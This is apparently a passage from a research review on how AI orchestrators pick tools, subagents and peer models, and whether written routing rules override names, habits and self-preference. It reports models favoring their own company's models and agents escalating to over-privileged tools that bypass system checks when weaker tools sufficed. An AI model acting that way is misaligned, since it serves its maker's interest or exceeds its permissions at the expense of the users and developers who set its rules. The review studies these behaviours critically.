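*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents abandon a tool that no longer works. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that could do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The first group worked for 15 turns and the second for the next 25. Ye then continued each conversation in three ways: the second group kept working, the first came back, or the third worked for the first time. Because all three versions shared the same history, differences between them came from which group worked next.

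The second column of the table shows the share of turns on which the agent completed its task when nothing changed, and the third column shows that share when the third group took over. The last two columns show a separate accuracy score with and without an extra instruction.

| Model | No change | Third group takes over | Accuracy, default prompt | Accuracy, extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
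| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 coped best because it kept calling several groups, which usually included the working one. The other models more often settled on a fixed routine and left the working group out. This difference explains GPT-5.5's low accuracy under the default prompt, since the score penalizes every call to a group that doesn't work:

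$$\Phi = \prod_{k} s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of calls that went to the working group in the stretch of conversation after the $k$-th scheduled switch point. An agent that sends half its calls to that group in each of two stretches scores 0.25, even if it completes every task.

The extra instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. It greatly improved the scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek but barely helped the other two models. With the instruction, MiMo missed the new working group more often, on 44% of turns instead of 34%. So for the stronger models, a sentence in the prompt could largely override a routine formed during the conversation. The samples were small, with 16 runs per model under the default prompt and 8 with the instruction.

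Descriptions affected these routines too. In other tasks, Ye described the groups either as rival providers of the same service or as complementary parts of one service. The agents used fewer groups per turn when the descriptions presented the groups as rivals. With five storage providers, GPT-5.5 went from calling all five to about one.

#### Bias or sensible reuse?

Calling the same tool again is often sensible, because a successful call is evidence that the tool works, and often better evidence than anything in its description. Even the agents that ignored the third group in Ye's test had some reason to, since every earlier call to it had failed. After the change, MiMo sent only 17% of its calls to the third group. It sent 82% to the first group when that one came back, having used it successfully before.

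Reusing a tool becomes a fault when the agent ignores new evidence. Ye's agents kept choosing their usual tools even though those tools were now failing. TBMT found a different kind of error, in which agents repeated an earlier tool choice when a later request needed a different tool.

An arbitrary first choice can also affect later ones. If an orchestrator picks `security-auditor` only because it is at the top of the list, and the work goes well, the conversation contains a success for `security-auditor` and none for `general-helper`. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* describes a similar risk for groups of agents that see each other's recommendations, where even a small position bias could make them all converge on whatever was at the top early on. Shuffling the list later in the conversation might not undo the effect of the orchestrator's first choice,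 because the earlier calls would still be there.

Reuse is easier to judge when a routing rule specifies the correct subagent. To test it, a developer could start half the conversations with a successful call to `security-auditor` for a different task and half with one to `general-helper`, then make the login request in all of them. If the orchestrator follows the rule less often after the `security-auditor` call, its earlier choice is influencing the new one despite the rule.

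## Choosing among other AI models

An orchestrator that follows the login rule and picks `general-helper` may still have to decide which AI model that subagent runs on, because the `Agent` call in Claude Code has an optional model setting. In other systems, the orchestrator calls models directly as tools. In both cases, the models are often well-known products with different prices, and some may come from the company that made the orchestrator.

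### Best results, lowest cost

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study of this choice in *ToolOrchestra*. They gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert-level questions in many fields. Each orchestrator could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B or Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and was instructed to get the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called either itself or GPT-5-mini in 98% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 in 73% of cases, compared with an expected 25%.

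GPT-5 favored models from its own family, while Qwen3-8B favored GPT-5, the strongest model on the list, over a larger Qwen model. The paper's introduction calls GPT-5's preference self-enhancement bias. Its appendix applies that term to Qwen3-8B's preference instead, which must be a mistake, since GPT-5 isn't a Qwen model.

The instruction in the prompt set a goal of good results at low cost, but gave no rule for which model to call. The two aims can conflict, since calling GPT-5 favors good results while calling GPT-5-mini favors low cost, so these percentages alone don't show that either model ignored the instruction.

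The main experiments are more informative because they include scores and costs. The orchestrators in these experiments could also call Llama-3.3-70B, two math models, search tools and a code interpreter. The table gives the average number of calls to other models per task across three benchmarks. It gives the cost per task in US cents, averaged over HLE and FRAMES. FRAMES tests factual questions that take several steps to answer.

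| Orchestrator | Calls to GPT-5 | Calls to GPT-5-mini | Calls to Llama-3.3-70B | Calls to other models | HLE score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 21.2 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 34.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
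| Orchestrator-8B (trained) | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 again made 98% of its model calls within its own family, and this hurt its results. With only search, code and similar basic tools, it scored 35.1 on HLE for 30.2 cents per task. Once it could call other models, each task cost about 12 cents less, but its HLE score fell by 14 points. Its scores on the other two benchmarks fell by 15 to 17 points.

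Llama-3.3-70B made more than half its model calls to another copy of itself. That is hard to justify on quality, because Llama scores 3.8 on HLE without tools, compared with 23.4 for GPT-5. As an orchestrator, Llama scored 11 points lower than Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that mostly called GPT-5.

Not every orchestrator favors its own model family. Both Qwen orchestrators called GPT-5 far more often than they called Qwen3-32B, and Claude Opus 4.1 had no Claude model to choose. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current orchestrators may choose differently.

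### Putting the price into training

Su and colleagues responded by training an orchestrator instead of rewording the prompt. They started from Qwen3-8B and used reinforcement learning with this reward for each attempt $\tau$ at a task:

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} \sum_k p_k\, m_k(\tau) & \text{if the attempt solved the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each $m_k$ measures one feature of the attempt: how often it called a particular tool, whether it was correct, how little it cost or how little time it took. The team rescaled each measure so that the lowest value in a batch of attempts became 0 and the highest became 1. If three correct attempts cost 5, 10 and 25 cents, their cost scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. The weight $p_k$, also between 0 and 1, reflects how much the user cares about that feature. A wrong answer earns nothing, however little it cost.

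The weights let the team train the orchestrator on written preferences. In one example, an employee with confidential data asks the orchestrator to avoid outside services as far as possible. The matching weights are 1 for local search and for two open models that the company can run itself, and 0 for web search and OpenAI's models. The orchestrator receives only the written request, so it gets a higher reward by turning that request into the right calls.

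To keep the orchestrator from always relying on the same tool, the team gave it a different random subset of tools in each training example and varied the prices. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, makes a quarter as many calls to GPT-5 as the untrained Qwen3-8B and scores 6.5 points higher on HLE at a third of the cost. The two models had the same tools and the same size, so the improvement comes from training. The result also shows that GPT-5's choices in the same setup were poor for both performance and cost, since a small model got better results for less money.

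The trained orchestrator still did best when choosing among models it hadn't seen in training. It scored 22.0 on HLE, against 17.8 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 16.4 for GPT-5, and cost less than half as much as either. With unfamiliar prices, it scored 36.9. It therefore seems to have learned something about reading descriptions and weighing costs, not just which models to call.

Su and colleagues also tested whether orchestrators follow written preferences about tools. On HLE questions with a preference attached, Orchestrator-8B scored 46.7, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40.2, GPT-5 scored 34.6 and the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 25.3. A wrong answer earns no credit even if the orchestrator followed the preference, so the score depends on both ability and obedience. Training raised this score by 85% but ordinary HLE accuracy by only 21%, which suggests that the orchestrator got better at following preferences.

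### What orchestrators know about their peers

An orchestrator might choose badly because it hasn't been told what the other models are good at. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying what orchestrators were told about the other models. It used 11 models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and one each from Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. Each model took a turn as orchestrator, with the other ten as its peers. The tasks came from GAIA (research questions for general assistants), τ-bench (simulated customer service under company policies) and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

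An orchestrator could solve a task alone or call a peer by name, up to ten times per task. The peer received only the subtask that the orchestrator wrote for it. In one condition, the orchestrator was given only its peers' names, so it had to rely on whatever it associated with them. In the other four, it could look up a profile of any peer. Three of these also put a summary of all the peers in the system prompt.

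The team had set aside a fifth of the tasks to measure each model on seven skills, such as numerical computation. For each delegation, a script identified the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using, and the team checked whether the orchestrator had picked the peer with the highest pass rate on that skill. Picking at random would select that peer about 10% of the time.

| Information about peers | Delegations scored | Sent to the best peer |
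|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Vendor claims and public rankings, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Measured pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries written by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

When the orchestrators saw only the models' names, they did little better than chance. Vendor claims and public rankings made them less likely to find the best peer, while measured pass rates helped.

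Gao and colleagues conclude that developers should let an orchestrator look up profiles instead of putting them in the prompt, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The fair comparison is between the two conditions with measured pass rates, which differ only in whether the prompt contains a summary. With so few delegations, an 8.7-point gap would appear by chance about one time in fifteen, even if all the delegations were independent.

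The rise from 14.2% to 29.5% is too large to put down to chance, but it could come from either the profiles or the instructions. Unlike the condition with names only, all four informed conditions included a written instruction to delegate when a peer had a materially higher pass rate on the relevant skill, and not when the gain was worth less than the cost. The percentages work out to 48 correct picks with names only and 36 with profiles on request, while delegations to other peers fell from 291 to 86. The share of correct picks therefore rose because the orchestrators sent much less work to other peers, not because they chose the best peer more often.

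A low percentage doesn't mean that an orchestrator broke the instruction either, since the instruction was to choose a better peer at a reasonable price, not the best one. The measure is also rough because, in the informed conditions, the script assigned 688 of 832 delegations to one skill, correct tool calling, its default label for tool calls that fit no other category.

Better choices didn't lead to better results overall. Average scores in the informed conditions stayed within 2.3 points of those in the names-only condition on every benchmark, and none of the overall differences was statistically clear. One reason is that the orchestrators rarely delegated, averaging at most 0.41 calls per task on GAIA and almost none on τ-bench. Among individual models, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6% to 57.1% on GAIA when it could look up profiles, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse in all four informed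 conditions.

Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would add 15 to 31 points, depending on the benchmark. They assume the orchestrator hands each whole task to the peer with the best pass rate and the peer maintains that rate. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because some pass rates came from only about ten tasks, and the highest of several noisy pass rates tends to be partly due to luck.

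### Nineteen calls to GPT-5.4

The same experiment offers a test of whether orchestrators favor models from their own company. If a company has $k$ models in a pool of $N$, an orchestrator from that company that chose its peers at random would pick a sibling at the rate

$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

Both numbers exclude the orchestrator because it can't call itself. GPT-5.5 had ten peers, and only GPT-5.4 came from OpenAI, so its chance rate was 1/10. Random choice would send about five of 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 sent it 19, or 36.5%, 3.65 times the chance rate.

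| Orchestrator | Delegations | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52 | 3.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 594 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 594 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | 0.70 |

Gao and colleagues describe the Anthropic models as neutral. The ratio is meaningless for the Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax models because the pool contained no other models from the same company.

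The result for GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be luck, unless most of the 19 calls came from a few tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio comes from five calls where chance predicts about three, so it is weak evidence. Even a ratio clearly above 1 doesn't show favoritism, because each of these orchestrators had exactly one sibling and may have chosen it for being good, cheap or well known.

### Were the favorites simply better?

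This explanation is plausible for Gemini 3 Flash. Its only sibling was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored about 93% on GAIA at a low cost per task, and orchestrators from other companies also sent Google's models more than their share of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's only sibling was the weaker Flash, and it called Flash less often than chance would predict. Both models' choices are roughly what we would expect if they selected other models for quality, regardless of which company made them.

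Anthropic's result was neutral, but other companies' orchestrators sent a disproportionate share of their delegations to Claude models. If the Claude orchestrators picked each other only at the chance rate, they may have favored Claude less than the other companies' orchestrators did.

GPT-5.5 is harder to explain this way, because it favored GPT-5.4, an older and less capable model. Price could be part of the reason. GPT-5.4 cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.5 over the whole experiment, and the prompt said that cost mattered. But several other models it could choose cost about the same as GPT-5.4 or less.

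The missing figure is how often orchestrators from other companies called GPT-5.4. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, used this kind of comparison to study code. They asked models to write programs that needed an outside service, such as a message queue, when several companies offered a suitable one. For each model, they calculated

$$\text{excess} = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{controls}}$$

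where $p_{\text{model}}$ is how often the model chose services from the company it was affiliated with, and $p_{\text{controls}}$ is how often three unaffiliated models chose those same services. If everyone prefers Google's message queue because it is popular, the subtraction removes that preference.

Six of the ten affiliated models still showed a clear excess, of up to 18.8 percentage points. The largest excess reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents and built whole repositories. So some models favor their own company more than general popularity explains, at least when choosing services for code.

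The same subtraction would work for delegation. GPT-5.5's excess would be 26.5 points if outsiders sent GPT-5.4 a tenth of their calls, and almost zero if they sent it a third. Gao and colleagues released their task records, so other researchers could calculate the excess.

A more direct check is to measure every candidate on the task. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems*, Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues (2025) measured 26 small models that caption, generate or analyze images. The orchestrator was GPT-4o-mini, running in a framework called JARVIS. For captions, it chose the same model for every prompt, although another was more accurate and used slightly less energy. The more accurate model had only 44 likes on Hugging Face, the site that hosts these models. JARVIS is designed to prioritize models with many likes, so this first result is better evidence about the framework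 than about the orchestrator.

The team then removed the popularity figures. In a test of finding objects in pictures, GPT-4o-mini chose DETR-R-101 in 99.82% of cases. It explained that this model performed better than DETR-R-50. The descriptions didn't include this information, so it was probably relying on something it had learned in training. The belief was useful, as accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 65.0% when the orchestrator could see the popularity figures and 71.3% with the team's own selection method. For questions about images, however, the orchestrator always chose a model that scored 0.41, although another scored 0.53 with almost the same energy use. For more than a quarter of its choices, another model was more accurate and used less energy, and this was true in both versions of the test.

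A model's reputation can be a fair guide for one task and a poor one for another. The orchestrator's favorite model is not the best choice often enough that a developer can't assume it is.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that an instruction did little to correct favoritism in a different setting. They had models rate job candidates and AI products, some of which were connected to the model itself. The models favored the option linked to themselves 65.6% of the time without the instruction and 64.9% of the time when told to be "neutral and unbiased".

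The study didn't test delegation, and the options' ratings differed by only a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale. The preference followed whichever identity the system prompt assigned, so GPT-4o tended to favor Gemini when told that it was Gemini. A researcher could therefore tell GPT-5.5 that it is a Google model and see whether it still calls GPT-5.4. If it does, the cause is more likely to be what it has learned about GPT-5.4 than a preference for itself.

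### Hiding the names of models

Another option is to hide the models' names from the router. In *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) trained a router to choose among more than 50 open models, picking those least likely to answer a question with a social stereotype. During training they replaced each model's name with an identifier such as "model_7", so that the router wouldn't overfit to dominant names like Llama and Qwen. The function masking in *Hammer* hid tool names in a similar way. The router picked suitable models more reliably than random selection did, but Du and colleagues don't report results with the real names, so the effect of the masking is unknown.

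Their router could learn about "model_7" from that model's answers in its training data. An orchestrator that works only from a prompt would have no information about "model_7" unless the developer supplied a description. For such an orchestrator, masking would remove the useful association with DETR-R-101 along with the harmful ones, and its choices would depend on how accurate the developer's descriptions were.

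## How far written rules override these influences

Most of the experiments described so far, on names, descriptions, list order and habits, did not include routing rules. They show that all four influence an orchestrator, but not that any of them overrides a rule.

A few studies included instructions, but none settles how far written rules override these influences. Su and colleagues asked for low costs but also for the best results, and Ye's extra instruction changed routines that had formed during the conversation, not in training.

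### What a conflict test needs

To test the login rule, a developer would compare four conditions, separately varying whether the system prompt contains the rule and whether the metadata favors a choice that breaks it. When the metadata is neutral, the subagents might be named `agent-a`, `agent-b` and `agent-c`, with descriptions that don't mention security.

| | Names and descriptions suggest `security-auditor` | Bland names and descriptions |
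|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | Measures the pull of the metadata | Measures any leftover preference, such as list order |
| **Rule names the general subagent** | The conflict | Measures how well the rule works unopposed |

Let $F$ be the share of requests that go to the subagent named in the rule. What the conflicting association costs the rule is the difference between the two cells in the bottom row:

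$$\text{cost} = F_{\text{bland}} - F_{\text{conflict}}$$

In the made-up example from the first section, the orchestrator followed the rule for 40 of 100 login requests. To tell whether the association outweighs the rule or the rule itself is the problem, we also need the count with bland metadata. If the orchestrator followed the rule 96 times with bland metadata, the association lowers compliance by 56 points and outweighs the rule. If it followed the rule only 45 times, the association lowers compliance by just 5 points, and the problem is the rule itself.

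The developer would also need to shuffle the list, try several wordings of the rule, and use many different login requests, since repeating one request 100 times shows only how the orchestrator handles that request. The developer should count changes the orchestrator makes itself as a separate outcome.

Several of the experiments below measure how much an instruction changes what a model would otherwise do, but none of them fills in all four cells for a routing rule.

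### An instruction to use the least powerful tool

The most thorough of these comes from Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They gave eight models 544 scenarios in which some tools had far more power than the task required. In one, the user asks to change an employee's manager. The tool `update_hris_manager_field` makes the change through the normal personnel system, while `direct_db_manager_override` writes straight to the database and bypasses that system's checks.

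The scenarios come from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that Yang, Bu and colleagues built to study this kind of choice (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026). Each scenario has three standard tools and three powerful ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, and an automatic check removed descriptions that made the standard tools look weak. An agent therefore never needs a powerful tool. But the first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is down for maintenance. A second call to the same tool works, and powerful tools work every time.

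The main measure is premature escalation, which means calling a powerful tool while a standard one remains untried. More generally, let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and $U_i$ the set of tools that could do the job and that the agent hasn't yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad\text{with}\quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h)$$

In words, a less powerful tool that would have worked was still available.

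Parkinson and colleagues ran every scenario under five conditions. The first had an ordinary system prompt. The second replaced it with an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions, to avoid powerful tools "unless absolutely required", and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same level first. In the third, each tool's description ended with a privilege label such as "administer, cost 9/10", and the system prompt explained the labels but didn't instruct the model to choose low-cost tools. The fourth combined the instruction with the labels. The fifth used labels in the same format for an irrelevant property, each tool's typical response time.

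The table gives the share of scenarios with premature escalation.

| Model | No signal | Instruction | Privilege labels | Both | Irrelevant labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 21.3% | 48.0% | 6.8% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 29.8% | 40.6% | 16.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 9.9% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
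| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% |

Qwen3-30B-A3B had the most room to improve. Without a signal, it escalated prematurely in about 345 of the 544 scenarios. The labels reduced that to 261, the instruction to 116, and the two together to 37. If the two had worked independently, each removing the same share of escalations as it did alone, premature escalation would have remained in about 16% of scenarios instead of 6.8%. One likely reason is that the labels identify the powerful tools, which the model must otherwise infer from the descriptions, while only the instruction directs it to avoid them.

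The instruction worked better than the labels on all three Qwen models, by 9 to 27 points. On DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-5.2, the two were within 2 points, too close to tell which worked better. Labels did better only on Llama, but that result is misleading because they also cut the share of tasks Llama completed from 82.0% to 45.2%. The drop was largely due to Llama calling tools that didn't exist, which it did in 296 scenarios with labels, up from 96. Claude escalated too rarely for any signal to make a measurable difference.

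This evidence shows that rules have some effect. Irrelevant labels didn't reduce escalation on any model, so the privilege labels didn't help merely by adding text to the descriptions. The instruction had no similar control, and ordinary rewording of a system prompt can also change a model's choices. But those changes are unpredictable, whereas here all eight rates fell, and the drop was statistically clear on every model except Claude.

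#### What was the instruction up against?

The instruction and the labels both favored the standard tools, so the experiment compares the strength of two signals that agree and doesn't show what happens when they conflict. The instruction did oppose each model's tendency to choose a powerful tool, but that tendency seems to have had little to do with names and descriptions.

Qwen3-30B-A3B turned to powerful tools mostly in reaction to errors. When every tool worked the first time, it used a powerful tool in only 6.1% of scenarios, and the instruction lowered that to 0.4%. GPT-5.2, one of the eleven models Yang and colleagues tested, showed a similar pattern. It went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, escalated after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

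An orchestrator facing the login request hasn't had any errors yet, so its choice most resembles the first call in each scenario. The instruction also reduced the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's first calls that went to a powerful tool, from 5.9% to 0.7%, compared with 3.1% for labels alone. But the preference was weak to begin with, so this is little evidence that an instruction would override a strong one. The same scenarios could become a proper conflict test if someone kept the instruction and added praise like Wang's to the powerful tools' descriptions.

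### Delaying is easier than avoiding

A model can reduce premature escalation without giving up powerful tools. It only has to try all three standard tools first, and after that the main measure no longer counts an escalation. Parkinson and colleagues call this delayed escalation, and they call it avoided escalation when the agent completes the task without any powerful tool. Their figures give this breakdown for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

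| | Premature | Delayed | Avoided | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 63.4% | 24.3% | 11.8% | 0.5% |
| Privilege labels | 48.0% | 37.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Instruction | 21.3% | 53.1% | 24.4% | 1.2% |
| Both | 6.8% | 60.7% | 31.2% | 1.3% |

Labels alone reduced premature escalation by 15.4 points but increased delayed escalation by 13.2, so they mostly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. The instruction doubled the share of tasks the model completed safely, but about two-thirds of its effect was also to delay escalation. With both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3-30B-A3B still used a powerful tool in 67.5% of scenarios.

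Larger models sometimes avoided powerful tools entirely instead of only delaying their use. Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.8% of tasks without a powerful tool when it had no signal, 39.5% with the instruction and 51.1% with both the instruction and labels. When publishing one article without a signal, it tried a standard tool, got an error and escalated to a powerful tool. With labels, it escalated to the same powerful tool only after all three standard tools returned errors. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool, which worked.

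A delayed escalation breaks the rule less clearly than the figures suggest. The instruction is to retry a failed tool *or* try others at the same level first, and an agent that has tried three standard tools and seen three errors has done that. A retry would have worked, so a powerful tool wasn't absolutely required, but the agent couldn't know that. So some of what looks like weak obedience is a reasonable reading of a loosely worded rule. The login rule leaves less room for interpretation because it names the subagent.

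A low completion rate can also reflect caution. Without a signal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It often said it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. With the instruction, which mentions retrying, it completed 32.0%, nearly all of them safely.

Yang and colleagues, who wrote the instruction, concluded that prompts give only limited help once tools start to fail. This fits the results for any use of a powerful tool, which fell only from 87.7% to 74.4% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but fits the results for premature use much less well.

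The results come from one run per condition with one tool order, so they don't show how much the rates would vary across runs or tool orders. The labels also separated standard from powerful tools perfectly in every scenario, which real labels might not do. However, in a smaller test on the two small Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the cost figures were replaced with random ones.

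### A plan written for the task

An instruction about minimum permissions applies to thousands of tasks, and the model has to work out what it means for each one. At the other extreme, an instruction specifies every assignment in advance. *MS-Eval* tested this in its Oracle condition, which put the annotators' plan for each task into the user's request and required the orchestrator to follow it.

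To measure agreement, the benchmark divides the orchestrator's delegations and the plan's into units of work and counts how many match. Precision $P$ is the share of the orchestrator's units that appear in the plan, recall $R$ is the share of the plan's units that the orchestrator delegated, and the overall score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

This comparison tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the general set of subagents both with and without the annotators' plan. Without the plan, precision was 48.0% and recall was 18.8%, for a score of 27.1%. Recall was low because the model often worked alone. With the plan, precision was 88.8% and recall was 96.6%, for a score of 92.5%. Under-delegation fell from 52.8% to 2.2%, and over-delegation from 9.0% to 1.3%. When the model instead had to get a plan from its own Planner subagent and follow it, the score was only 44.1%, so the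 content of the annotators' plan mattered as well as the requirement to have one.

So a default that a developer might have mistaken for a fixed trait of the model almost disappeared when the request spelled out what to do. This is strong evidence that orchestrators can follow delegation instructions. It is weaker evidence about what happens when instructions conflict with learned associations, because a plan that uses subagents named `Explorer` and `Coder` is unlikely to conflict much with them. The plan was also in the user's request instead of the system prompt, and developers can't write one by hand for every task.

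Obeying the written rules didn't raise the model's success rate. On the tasks it delegated and completed, the model needed about 13% fewer critical steps than when it worked alone, but *MS-Eval*'s cost score implies that it spent roughly three times as much.

### A routing table in Claude Code

MadAppGang's *We Built 30+ AI Agents. Claude Ignored All of Them* comes closest to testing an ordinary routing rule, though only informally. It describes attempts to get Claude Code to use a set of custom subagents. The team wrote 14 test prompts and checked the transcripts to see which subagent, if any, Claude called first.

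Claude used the right subagent in all five prompts that named one. It failed on two that didn't, one asking it to research authentication patterns and the other to build a caching layer with tests. Both times it did the work itself with its own search and editing tools. MadAppGang reports this baseline as 11 passes out of 14, but the counting method it used for its final run would give 12.

The team first rewrote the subagents' descriptions three times, making them longer and more specific, then adding worked examples, then adding an order to always delegate research to the research subagent. Claude still did both tasks itself each time. The team then put a 14-line table in CLAUDE.md that matched kinds of task with subagents. Claude now delegated both tasks but sent the caching layer to a subagent for investigating code, apparently because the prompt mentioned "our plugin system". After the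 team added a line to distinguish building from understanding, both prompts passed, as did the full set of 14.

It then moved the same table into a skill, a package of instructions that Claude can choose to load. The table below covers only the two difficult prompts.

| Setup | Research prompt | Caching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | Worked alone | Worked alone |
| Table in an optional skill | Worked alone | Worked alone |
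| Optional skill, and improved descriptions | Correct | Worked alone |
| Optional skill, and a prompt telling Claude to load it | Correct | Correct |
| Table in CLAUDE.md, and improved descriptions | Correct | Correct |
| Table loaded by a command that the user types | Correct | Correct |

Claude never loaded the skill unless the prompt told it to. Once the table was in its context, however it got there, Claude delegated correctly, even with the original one-line descriptions.

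Each cell is a single run, and at least one result shows that single runs are unreliable. The improved descriptions had failed on the research prompt three times but passed in the third row, even though Claude never opened the accompanying skill. The pass was due either to chance or to the presence of the skill's name. The first two rows also list identical running times for both prompts, down to the second, which would be surprising for separate runs.

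Across the two difficult prompts, the post reports 22 runs, excluding apparent duplicates. Claude picked the right subagent in 9 of the 10 runs with the table in its context and in 1 of the 12 without it. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the team chose these two prompts because they were failing, and it adjusted the table after seeing a mistake. The post also doesn't identify the Claude model used, and models differ widely in how readily they delegate.

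MadAppGang concludes that Claude reads subagents' descriptions only after it has decided to delegate, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The descriptions are in the prompt before Claude decides anything, and one apparently did lead it to delegate a task. A simpler explanation is that Claude had good tools of its own, and a subagent's description, however emphatic, wasn't enough reason to delegate. Assertive descriptions had a large effect in Faghih and colleagues' experiments, but there the model was choosing between two equivalent tools, neither of which it clearly preferred.

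This test set a written rule against the orchestrator's default of working alone, and the orchestrator followed the rule. The one failure came from overlapping categories in the table, and the team fixed it by rewriting the rule. None of the subagents had a name that contradicted its assignment.

### Vercel's test, and what instruction files change

The idea for the table came from a similar experiment with documentation. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested whether coding agents could use new features of Next.js, the company's web framework, that were missing from the models' training data. Many coding agents automatically load AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions much like CLAUDE.md.

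| What the agent had | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation in an optional skill | 53% |
| The skill, and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

Agents opened the optional skill in 44% of cases. An instruction to use it raised that to more than 95%, but the wording of the instruction affected the results. Agents told that they must invoke the skill sometimes followed the documentation and overlooked the project itself. In one test, they wrote the page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first, agents got both right.

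Vercel attributes the success of AGENTS.md mainly to the agent no longer having to decide whether to look something up. That can't be the whole explanation, because with the instruction, agents opened the skill almost every time and still scored 21 points lower. The index also came with its own instruction to prefer retrieved documentation over what the model had learned in training. No condition tested the index without this written rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown.

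The experiment tested how to give agents information they lack. An agent that fails because it has never seen a feature needs facts, while an orchestrator that picks `security-auditor` already has every name it needs. For routing, the experiment suggests only that text an agent has to fetch may never reach it. The result convinced Next.js to include an AGENTS.md file by default in new projects from version 16.2 (Next.js, 2026).

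Broader tests of such files found that agents follow them but don't do much better work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 code repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files. Each combination tried every task with and without the file. The agents followed the instructions well, which led them to explore and test more. But developers' files raised the success rate by only 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly and raised costs by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness across three Python repositories, though one way of supplying the file reduced wasted test runs.

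These results don't contradict Vercel's, because Vercel chose tasks for which the models lacked information and then supplied it. But they show why success rates are a poor measure of how often a model follows rules. An orchestrator could follow the login rule every time and produce the same checkbox as if it had broken the rule.

### System prompts against competing instructions

A developer who puts the login rule in a system prompt relies on the model to give that prompt priority. Several benchmarks test whether models do this by adding a later message that conflicts with the system prompt.

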